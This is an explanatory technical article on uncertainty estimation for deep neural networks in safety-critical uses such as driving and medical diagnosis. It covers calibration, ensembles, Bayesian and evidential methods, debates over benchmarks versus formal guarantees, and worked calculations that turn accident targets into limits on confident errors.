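# Uncertainty estimates for safety-critical deep learning: benchmarks and guarantees

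## What an uncertainty estimate is and how a deep network produces one

Uncertainty quantification means attaching to each model output a number, interval or set that indicates how far the output may be wrong. The models here are deep neural networks, which are programs with many layers of adjustable weights. They learn from labelled examples to turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the name of an object. An ordinary deep network returns an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, with no reliable indication of the answer's quality. This is itself a hazard in a safety-critical system, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause grave damage.

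David MacKay and Radford Neal applied Bayesian methods to neural networks in the first half of the 1990s, but most of the methods now used to estimate uncertainty date from 2015 or later.

Suppose a classifier in a car reads a 30 speed-limit sign, partly covered by snow, as 80. The car accepts a reading only if the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class, is at least 90%. If the confidence is 97%, the car adopts 80 as the limit. If it is 48%, the car rejects the reading and keeps to the limit on its map or asks the driver to take over. A test of accuracy counts both outputs as the same mistake, even though only the first makes the car adopt the wrong limit. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) similarly notes that a person overseeing a system may not question a wrong answer given at 95% confidence, while a report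 of high uncertainty lets them step in first. In medicine, the usual fallback is a doctor. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic system that refers its uncertain cases to an expert.

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise hands the decision to a person. Each handover takes up a driver's attention or a radiologist's time, so a classifier with low confidence on every image would be useless, even though it would cause no confident errors. The designer needs a score that separates wrong answers from right ones.

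### Softmax confidence and calibration

The simplest such score comes free with any classifier. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits for the limits 30, 50 and 80 are 4, 2 and 1, the softmax probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the confidence is 84%. This takes a single run of the input through the network, called a forward pass.

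The formula does not guarantee that answers given at 84% confidence will be right 84% of the time. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this no longer held. They compared LeNet, an old five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They sorted the answers into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The gap was 4.85 percentage points for LeNet and 16.53 for the ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

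Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the training loss. These networks learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which keeps falling as the probability of the correct class rises towards one. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower the loss by making its probabilities more extreme. In one training run, the test loss rose in the later stages while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities got worse. They also found that calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks and in those with a weaker penalty on large weights, though they did not claim to have shown that these features caused it.

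They recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the probabilities in the example become about 63%, 23% and 14%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. T is the only parameter, and the engineer chooses it by minimising the negative log-likelihood on calibration data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. On the 110-layer ResNet, this cut the average gap from 16.53 points to 1.26. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with thousands of parameters, overfitted the small calibration set and increased the gap to 25.49 points.

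It is no longer safe to assume that a network is overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested newer image networks on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, and found them underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger average calibration gap (9.4 points against 3.8). Temperature scaling worked here too, reducing ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points. On heavily corrupted images, however, it could make the gap larger. For a network called EVA, scaling fitted on clean images left the gap at the highest level of corruption 3.4 points larger than it was without correction.

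Conclusions about calibration from one field may not hold in another. In the same experiments, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on four sets of medical images, regardless of generation. An engineer therefore has to measure the direction and size of the calibration error on the model and kind of data that will be used. Underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, but it still causes unnecessary handovers.

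A classifier can also be well calibrated without indicating which of its predictions are wrong. Suppose the sign classifier is right on 90% of images and reports 90% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Temperature scaling does little to fix this because it applies the same T to a clear photograph and to an image unlike any in the training data. The more elaborate methods try to produce a score that distinguishes between such images.

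### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most of those methods rest on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not remove it. For example, a distant speed limit sign that fills only six pixels may read 30 or 80. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. A network trained only on German signs has epistemic uncertainty about Japanese ones. He et al. attribute epistemic uncertainty to unsuitable network design, imperfect learning of the weights, and differences between the training data and the data in use.

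The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. A better camera or a shorter reading distance reduces uncertainty about six-pixel signs, while training on Japanese pictures reduces uncertainty about Japanese signs. The second kind of uncertainty should also be high for out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind the training data did not contain.

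The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that had counted as irreducible, as a second camera would for the distant sign. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) give the example of a die roll, which is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion in enough detail. They allow one firm exception, the randomness of quantum events such as radioactive decay. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), the two terms spread through machine learning after work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017, and the view built on them contains contradictions. Some of these appear only in the numbers that real methods produce.

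### How each family of methods produces its estimate

Earlier surveys mostly sorted the methods by network architecture or by their relation to Bayesian statistics. Gillis and Trappenberg sort them by how the computation produces the uncertainty and by how much of the network takes part. A method can train several separate predictors, draw random samples from a distribution over weights, or calculate the uncertainty with a formula in one pass. It can apply the procedure to the full network, to the last layer only, or to a single fixed network. He et al. group the methods by whether they capture uncertainty from the model, the data, or both. Their scheme suits someone who already knows which source dominates an application. Gillis and Trappenberg's scheme is a better guide to how much computation a method needs, and the descriptions below follow it loosely.

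A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights where an ordinary network has one fixed value for each. The designer starts from a prior distribution, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D into a posterior distribution p(w | D), which favours weights w that fit the data. The prediction for an input x is then an average over all possible weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

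Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, often an independent bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws weights by a random walk whose samples eventually follow the true posterior, but there is no general way to know how long the walk must be. With either method, practitioners then run each input through several sampled sets of weights and examine the spread of the outputs. The Laplace approximation takes less computation and uses the curvature of the loss to fit a bell curve around the weights of a trained network. Engineers often apply it to the last layer alone.

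Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally disable dropout after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network many times with different units missing each time, and takes the average output as the prediction and the variation as its uncertainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that dropout training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a model called a deep Gaussian process. The method is easy to add, but its samples all come from similar versions of one trained network, and the size of the uncertainty estimate depends on the dropout rate.

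A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, commonly five, each trained separately from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. Later work attributed its good results to the variety among the networks, since different starting points lead training to distinct solutions that agree on familiar inputs and can diverge on others. BatchEnsemble uses fewer resources by deriving all its members from one shared set of weights, but Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 experiment in which those members computed nearly identical functions, so the ensemble behaved much like one network.

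Evidential networks avoid repeated runs by predicting a distribution over probabilities. For a classifier, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. The parameters (2, 1, 1) and (200, 100, 100) both give average probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, but the second set represents a hundred times as much evidence. The method treats a low parameter total as high epistemic uncertainty. The network learns to output these parameters through ordinary training with a modified loss. The scale of the evidence is hard to calibrate, and the basic version tends to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. One variant, the prior network, counters this by also training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which helps to the extent that they resemble the inputs the system later receives.

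Distance-based methods also need only one pass. They compare an input with the training data in the network's feature space, the internal representation just before the final decision. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits a mixture of bell curves to the training features and treats a low density at the new input as epistemic uncertainty. The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process replaces the last layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Both methods need unlike inputs to be far apart in feature space, but an ordinary network may place a Japanese sign next to a German one. They therefore constrain the network during training to roughly preserve distances between inputs.

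Conformal prediction can be applied to any of the methods above. It uses calibration data to set a threshold on the model's scores and returns a prediction set, such as {30, 50}, that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds on average over inputs, provided that the calibration data and the new data are interchangeable.

The computational requirements in the table follow the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg. S is the number of random samples, and M is the number of ensemble members.

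| Method | Forward passes per input | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | None |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | None; one number fitted on calibration data |
| Bayesian network, variational | S | About twice the normal cost |
| Bayesian network, Monte Carlo sampling | S | Very high |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | 1 | None; a curvature calculation after training |
| Monte Carlo dropout | S | None if the network already uses dropout |
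| Deep ensemble | M, commonly 5 | M full training runs |
| Evidential network | 1 | One run with a modified loss; some variants need unfamiliar examples |
| Distance-based methods | 1 | One run with constraints on the features, for some a density fit |
| Conformal prediction | As for the wrapped model | None; needs calibration data |

For a car, the middle column can matter more than the last one, because training happens once, in a data centre, while the network runs repeatedly as the car drives. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds, five ensemble members take 50 milliseconds one after another, or need five times the computing hardware to run side by side.

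### A worked example with five ensemble members

An ensemble returns several sets of probabilities, which still have to be turned into a score. The standard tool is entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, which for three classes gives 1.58 bits.

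Suppose five networks process one image of a half-covered sign.

| Member | Limit 30 | Limit 50 | Limit 80 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Mean prediction | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 1.25 |

The ensemble's answer is 30, with a confidence of 54%. The entropy of the mean prediction, 1.25 bits, is the total uncertainty. The average of the five members' own entropies is 0.87 bits, and the usual reading takes this as the aleatoric part, the ambiguity that remains within a typical member. The difference, 1.25 − 0.87 = 0.38 bits, is the part due to disagreement between members, and it serves as the epistemic part. In general form:

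total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The mutual information measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which member is correct. If all five members had returned 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06, the confidence and total uncertainty would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero because the members would agree. The same calculation applies to samples from a Bayesian network or Monte Carlo dropout.

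Researchers dispute what the two parts mean, although the arithmetic is sound. Gillis and Trappenberg report a known weakness, which is that the disagreement term stays small when the members' predictions are all uncertain in different ways. For example, three members with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) each assign the highest probability to a different limit, but the term is only 0.10 bits out of a total of 1.58.

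Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner for a yes-or-no question that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum by the disagreement measure, but close to the minimum for another school of thought, which counts how many models remain plausible. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of many methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates, which are meant to measure noise, detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic estimates, which are meant to measure lack of knowledge. Given this evidence, an engineer should not assume that a method's two estimates provide separate information.

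A more basic objection is that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the common definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the kind that more data reduces, contradicts the common measure of it. In the paper's example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, a hidden bit determines the label, and data from the first region contain no information about that bit. The measure counts all the uncertainty about the second region, one bit, as epistemic. More data from the first region cannot reduce it, but one observation from the second removes it. For a driving system, this means that another million pictures from the same fleet may not reduce uncertainty about roads in another country, even when a single drive there would.

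Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble depends on the training procedure and can vanish while the real lack of knowledge stays the same. For example, five networks trained on the same incomplete set of signs can all classify an unfamiliar sign as 80 with high confidence, which makes the disagreement term close to zero.

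## The argument that benchmarks and guarantees must come first

Five networks can agree on a wrong reading of an unfamiliar sign, so a carmaker needs some reason to trust their uncertainty estimate before relying on it. Postels and colleagues wrote in 2019 that quantifying the uncertainty of neural networks "is a prerequisite for their deployment and use in safety-critical applications". Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, quote that sentence as an example of researchers' common habit of asserting that uncertainty estimates make systems safer without explaining how. Spelled out, the argument is roughly as follows.

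1. A deep network will make errors in use, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs that will cause them.
2. Where an error can kill, the system must detect likely errors while it is running, so that a fallback can take over. This is the job of the uncertainty estimate.
3. The estimate can itself fail, by giving high confidence to a wrong answer. The developer needs to know how often this happens before anyone is at risk.
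4. That knowledge can come from tests that others can repeat and compare (a benchmark) or from a proof that the failure rate stays below some bound (a guarantee). Tests cover only the conditions that the testers tried, and a proof holds only under its assumptions, so a safety-critical use needs both.
5. Current methods have neither an agreed benchmark nor a guarantee that holds under realistic conditions.

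The conclusion is that no deep network should be deployed where safety depends on its uncertainty estimate until benchmarks and guarantees both exist. The first and third steps are hard to dispute. The second is weaker than it looks, because other parts of a system can also catch errors. The fourth requires two kinds of evidence where one might be enough.

### Five obstacles to adoption

The case for benchmarks owes much to a broad survey of uncertainty in neural networks, first released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. The survey gave five reasons why safety-critical applications had made little use of the available methods.

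They first complained that hardly anyone had validated the methods on real problems. Most development used standard collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are a poor guide to performance on low-resolution satellite images or data from noisy sensors. Specialists in various fields had reported success with single methods, but no one had broadly compared the methods across real applications. This had not changed much by 2025, when *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* found only limited work on verifying detectors of unfamiliar inputs in safety-critical domains.

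There was also no standard test protocol. Experimental details differed from paper to paper, so an outsider could not tell which method was best. This has improved at least for images, where researchers now share data sets and reference algorithms. According to the same 2025 review, other domains still lack standard models, procedures and data to compare against. Even with a shared data set, researchers must make choices such as how many times to train each network, which matters because results vary with the random starting weights. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) is about benchmarks in Bayesian deep learning that fail because they use a single random seed.

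The third obstacle is that the usual measures cannot assess the uncertainty of a single decision. Suppose a sign classifier reports 95% confidence on each of 10,000 test images, and is right on 9,450 of the 9,900 clear images and 50 of the 100 snowy ones. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so its calibration error is zero, even though it is right on only half of the snowy signs. *CUBICS* (2026), which estimates a perception component's performance separately for each situation, contains a similar case. With all conditions pooled, the estimated recall for detecting people (the share of people present that the detector found) was about 65%, with almost no statistical uncertainty. But recall collapsed in fog at dawn or dusk, where the estimate was also much less certain. Estimating each situation separately exposes such failures, but a situation is a group of images, so the objection about single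 decisions still applied in 2026.

Fourth, uncertainty has no ground truth. A test image comes with the correct speed limit but not the correct confidence. Kirchhof and colleagues described conflicting definitions of uncertainty in 2025, which suggests that this obstacle is partly conceptual, because nobody can label a quantity whose meaning is in dispute.

Aravantinos and Schlicht avoid this problem by checking whether the uncertainty score crosses its threshold when the network is wrong. A safety engineer doesn't need to know whether 0.7 was the right number. Suppose the network mistakes a pedestrian for another object in 200 of 10,000 test images, and the uncertainty exceeds the threshold in 180 of them. The detection rate, which car safety standards call "diagnostic coverage", is 90%. In the other 20 images the network is both confident and wrong, so the remaining error rate is 0.2%.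 *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of the research on certification, also recommends judging uncertainty estimates by how well they predict errors. This requires only ordinary labels, but the result applies to one threshold and one kind of fault, and doesn't show whether the underlying probabilities are right.

The last obstacle is poor explainability. A driver who sees a confidence of 48% cannot tell whether the cause is snow on the sign, dirt on the lens or an unknown type of sign. Without knowing the cause, an engineer can hardly predict whether the score will still work on another road network. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty ought to give at least a rough diagnosis, but Kirchhof and colleagues cited evidence in 2025 that many methods' two estimates rise and fall together.

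The survey's remedies mostly concern testing. Its main proposal was a common protocol, with fixed data sets and measures for every type of uncertainty, that conferences and journals would encourage researchers to use. The protocol would include worst cases. For example, a network that is almost certain whether a traffic light is red or green should never be wrong. Experts in each field would compare several methods on their own data and publish both weaknesses and successes on a shared platform, which might grow out of Google's repository of uncertainty baselines. The survey also called for test data with known uncertainty, which would require closer study of how labelling introduces errors. Finally, it called for methods that explain their uncertainty, perhaps with help from physical models. It did not propose a mathematical guarantee. Other writers argue for one, but they differ a good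 deal in what they ask for.

### Who asks for a guarantee, and how strong a one

In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey from the German car industry and its academic partners, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) ask for less than a proof. They conclude that the methods they review "alone will not provide safe ML systems" and that developers need a safety argument built on practical evidence. They mention a proof that a network will give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but note that it needs strong assumptions, and they do not make such proofs a condition of use. *Safe AI* (2022) likewise calls for engineers to manage and assure uncertainty "to acceptable levels", which implies a limit on the uncertainty but leaves open how a developer would show that the system stays within that limit.

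Bensalem and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, go further and require developers to quantify both safety and performance "with error bounds". *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* states most clearly that tests are not enough. It describes the support for detectors of unfamiliar inputs as "at best only strong empirical evidence" and judges this insufficient for safety-critical use. A detector's score depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chooses, and there is no guaranteed limit on how often a dangerous input will pass as familiar. The review offers as a better model the work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network err. In that work, a proof can show that no change below a certain size alters the answer. An equivalent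 proof for unfamiliar inputs would first need a definition of everything that counts as unfamiliar, which is much harder to write than a limit on the size of a change.

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, share this distrust of tests but draw a different conclusion. They advise against relying on an ensemble when users must be able to trust it to flag likely failures. They also hold that nobody can currently give mathematical guarantees "without using unrealistic assumptions". Bayesian networks, for example, lose their guarantee once practitioners approximate the posterior. Rudner and Toner therefore settle for models that do well on carefully designed tests. If they are right, requiring a guarantee based on realistic assumptions before deployment would currently rule out deployment.

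In the most demanding proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues accept something close to that for the most dangerous systems. They argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee about the behaviour of the whole system. The guarantee would have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a certificate that others can audit. For a car, the world model would cover the motion of other road users, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision per hour. The strongest certificate is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A proven upper limit on the probability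 of a violation would also count, as would an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable as the computation continues.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is better evidence that theory is valuable than that builders should wait for it, since engineers kept building bridges while the theory developed. The loads on a bridge are also far easier to describe than everything that can happen in a street.

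### Objections and replies

An uncertainty score can be useful without being accurate. Suppose a hospital has enough doctors to re-read 200 of every 1,000 scans. Even if nobody knows what the scores mean, the hospital gains by choosing the 200 scans with the highest uncertainty, as long as errors are more common among them than among the rest. Rudner and Toner agree that methods designed to improve uncertainty estimates do so in most settings and can add a layer of safety.

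The danger lies in the other 800 scans. *Wasserstein Dropout* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2020) measured how badly uncertainty estimates fail in the worst cases. The paper divided each prediction error by the typical error the model had predicted for that input, then averaged the largest 1% of these ratios. Correct bell-curve uncertainties would give 2.9. Deep ensembles, among the three best-calibrated methods in the comparison, scored 7.8 on ordinary test data. When the test data contained a range of target values missing from training, their mean score rose to 87, and the worst of 110 trained models reached 2,268. The paper's own method did better, with 7.3 and 94, but was still far from ideal. Most of these data sets were small tables of numbers, so the extreme values may not apply to camera images, although an object detector with Monte Carlo dropout also scored 42 on street scenes.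 A good ranking is therefore enough where somebody also checks the unflagged cases or where the alternative is no check at all, but not for a car that acts on every confident output.

Delay can also cause harm. Suppose nurses at a rural clinic without an eye specialist miss 30 of every 100 cases of a disease, and a network with an unproven uncertainty estimate would miss 10. Waiting for a proof would then mean 20 more missed cases in every 100. This is a strong reason not to insist on proof, but the figure of 10 has to come from a test on similar patients with the clinic's own cameras. Rudner and Toner warn that a classifier trained on one hospital's equipment may fail on another's. The harm from delay is therefore a much stronger argument against requiring guarantees than against requiring tests. Delay also matters less where the existing alternative is good, as when an alert driver can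 keep control.

A single benchmark may not suit both medicine and driving because, as Aravantinos and Schlicht explain, the relevant faults depend on the network's function. For an object detector, they might include mistaking a car for a pedestrian or misjudging a vehicle's heading by a given angle. Aravantinos and Schlicht think a standard list is unlikely to appear soon. Benchmarks in a neighbouring field also have problems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks for AI safety in general and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend, among other things, mapping what a benchmark cannot measure. But the survey of 2021 asked for a common protocol rather than one universal set of images. Each sector could supply its own data and list of faults while measuring and reporting results in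 the same way. A carmaker could then compare methods on road scenes without assuming that the best one would also be best for retinal scans.

A guarantee can itself be dangerous because it may cover the wrong property. Suppose a method guarantees that its prediction sets contain the correct speed limit on 95% of images, and 5% of images are foggy. The guarantee can hold even if the set is wrong on every foggy image. A buyer who sees only "95%" may then remove checks that would have caught those errors. Rudner and Toner similarly warn that conformal prediction assumes the data stay the same, and that this assumption fails in the applications where better uncertainty estimates are most needed, often without anyone being able to detect the failure.

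It helps if developers state exactly what they guarantee and under which conditions, but someone still has to choose the right property. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is hard to define formally, and a verifier can only check the definition it receives. A test in fog would immediately expose the problem in the example, which is a good reason to want tests even where a proof exists.

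Aravantinos and Schlicht's most far-reaching objection is that safety is a property of a whole system, such as a car, and never of a neural network alone. A radar-based braking system could keep a car safe even when the camera network makes a wrong prediction with high confidence. If two components each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million cases. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cameras, radar and laser sensors.

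Independence, however, also needs evidence. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in fog, where each component fails 8% of the time, and failures in clear weather are rare enough to keep each component's overall failure rate at one in 1,000. Even if the components fail independently within each kind of weather, they fail together about 64 times in a million, which is 64 times as often as a designer who assumed full independence would expect. With redundancy, the designer has to estimate how often the components fail together instead of how uncertain the network is. That may be easier, but it still requires tests in the conditions that affect both components.

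Requiring both benchmarks and guarantees before any deployment is therefore too strict. Every network should still be tested under its conditions of use before it is deployed, because each of the replies above depends on such tests. The uncertainty estimate needs a stronger guarantee when the rest of the system covers less of the risk. If a network's confident errors would lead straight to an accident, it needs a proven bound or should stay out of service, but a measured detection rate is enough for a network with a well-tested independent backup.

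## Turning a safety target into an uncertainty requirement

A safety target limits harm, for example to one serious accident in ten million hours of driving. An uncertainty method produces only confidence scores, and how much harm a bad score causes depends on the rest of the car. The developer therefore has to convert the target into a limit on the network's confident errors, choose a method that can meet the limit, and show that it does.

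Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, divide this work into five steps:

1. Collect the requirements and describe the conditions in which the estimate must work.
2. Turn the requirements into criteria that a test can pass or fail.
3. Choose an uncertainty method whose properties match the criteria.
4. Decide how deeply to test each criterion, and on what kinds of data.
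5. Run the tests, look for structural weaknesses and judge the overall result.

After a failed test, the developer may have to revise the test, the test plan or the method itself.

### Requirements and acceptance criteria

Requirements are usually first stated in plain language. In one example from Sicking and colleagues, a network inspects a factory's products and passes uncertain cases to a person. The factory wants to automate as much inspection as possible while letting fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave defective. Technical constraints also count as requirements. If a supplier delivers a finished network to a carmaker but keeps the weights secret, the carmaker can only process the network's inputs and outputs, which rules out Monte Carlo dropout and every method that needs retraining.

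The uncertainty estimate usually has to work in a wider range of conditions than the network does. A carmaker may require its sign classifier to be accurate only in daylight and light rain. The classifier can be wrong in heavy snow, but its confidence must then be low. Sicking and colleagues recommend describing these conditions both with limits on properties such as lighting and traffic and with example scenes inside, outside and on the border of the intended range. Contradictions between the two descriptions reveal gaps in the specification.

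Each measurable requirement then becomes an acceptance criterion with three parts: a description of the data, a measure of quality and a threshold. For the sign classifier, the data might be partly covered signs on country roads, and the measure might be the share of signs that the network misreads with high confidence. Sicking and colleagues advise having several experts write criteria independently, then checking whether a method could satisfy all of them and still defeat their purpose. A classifier with low confidence on every image would meet any limit on confident errors but be useless, so the criteria must also measure how often the network gives a usable answer.

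### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) defines such a pair of measures. An answer counts as certain if its confidence is above a chosen threshold and uncertain otherwise. Each answer is also either correct or incorrect, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented test on 1,000 signs.

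| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 900: the car adopts the right limit | 5: the car adopts a wrong limit |
| Uncertain | 60: the fallback takes over needlessly | 35: the fallback prevents an error |

The remaining error rate is the share of all cases in which the network is certain and incorrect, here 5 of 1,000 signs, or 0.5%. The remaining accuracy rate is the share of all cases in which it is certain and correct, here 900 signs, or 90%. The other 9.5% go to the fallback. The error rate among accepted answers is slightly higher, at 5 in 905, but the remaining error rate is the right rate for calculating harm per hour because it already accounts for the cases sent to the fallback.

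Raising the threshold moves answers from certain to uncertain, so the remaining error rate and the remaining accuracy can only fall or stay the same. Each method therefore produces a curve of possible trade-offs between the two. At a given remaining error rate, the better method has the higher remaining accuracy.

### What five methods achieved

Henne and colleagues drew these curves for five methods on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), objects and animals in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs in 43 classes. Four of the methods were softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 samples, a deep ensemble of seven networks, and an evidential network. The fifth, learned confidence, gives the classifier an extra output c between 0 and 1. During training, the loss uses a blend of the network's probabilities p and the correct answer y,

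p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

and adds a penalty proportional to −log c. A low c reduces the loss on a wrong prediction but increases the penalty, so training favours a low c only on images that the network is likely to get wrong.

The deep ensemble had the best trade-off. On CIFAR-10, its remaining error rate fell from almost 12% to 2% when the remaining accuracy rate was allowed to drop to 75%. The network starts with roughly 88% correct answers, so the higher threshold sends about 23 of every 100 images to the fallback, including about ten confident errors and 13 correct answers. That might suit a clinic where a doctor can re-read a quarter of the scans, but a driver would be unlikely to accept so many handovers. On the much easier digits, the remaining error rate fell from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with only a slight loss of accuracy.

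On the traffic signs, softmax confidence performed almost as well as Monte Carlo dropout and learned confidence, but raising its threshold could not reduce the remaining error as far. Henne and colleagues attribute its good performance to their small six-layer network. With a larger network, VGG16, softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 was worse calibrated and less useful for removing errors. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that calibration was worse in deeper networks.

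Some of the comparisons were uneven. Learned confidence ran on VGG16 because it worked better there, so its second place on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect the larger network. The evidential network did so poorly on the traffic signs that Henne and colleagues left it out of those results. Monte Carlo dropout's predictions hardly varied between samples on VGG16, so sampling would have added almost no information. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the ranking might change in snow or in another country. An engineer with enough computing power for several passes per image has good reason to try an ensemble first. If the hardware allows only one pass, learned confidence is a reasonable candidate.

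### From confident errors to accidents

At one decision a second, a remaining error rate of 2% means 72 confident errors an hour, but most of them do no harm. If the car reads a speed limit of 50 as 30, it drives too slowly. If it reads 30 as 80, an accident still requires a hazard on the road ahead, and the map, the driver and the brakes must all fail to correct the speed. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) point out that network errors and system failures are correlated but not equivalent. They add that researchers nearly always evaluate monitors on network errors, even though monitors are meant to prevent system failures.

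Errors in successive frames also tend to have a common cause. A camera may record the same sign with the same snow on it in 30 frames, and the same network processes them all, so 30 confident errors can amount to one misread sign. This lowers the number of dangerous events per hour, but it also makes repeated readings a weak safeguard. If errors were independent, a 2% error rate would produce three in a row only 8 times in a million, and requiring three matching readings would almost solve the problem. When snow causes the errors, the chance of three in a row stays close to 2%. The engineer should therefore count misread signs rather than misread frames.

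With these corrections, the conversion is a short formula:

accidents per hour = N × r × a

N is the number of separate signs per hour, r is the remaining error rate per sign, and a is the probability that a confident misreading leads to an accident. Suppose the carmaker allows sign reading to cause one serious accident in ten million hours, the car passes 20 signs an hour, and one confident misreading in 10,000 ends in such an accident. Then

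r ≤ 10⁻⁷ / (20 × 10⁻⁴) = 5 × 10⁻⁵

or one confident misreading in 20,000 signs. If one confident error in ten caused an accident, as it might for a pedestrian detector that controls the brakes, the limit would be one in 20 million.

The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. Sicking and colleagues call the step from a tolerable collision rate to a threshold for one network "an inevitably qualitative process", because it needs extra assumptions about every component in between. In the example, the least certain number is a, which has to come from simulation, accident records or an analysis of the other safeguards. If its true value is ten times higher than the estimate, the limit on r must be ten times lower. Multiplying averages also understates the risk if snow raises both r and a, as with the two components that both fail more often in fog. It is safer to apply the formula separately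 to each kind of weather and add the results.

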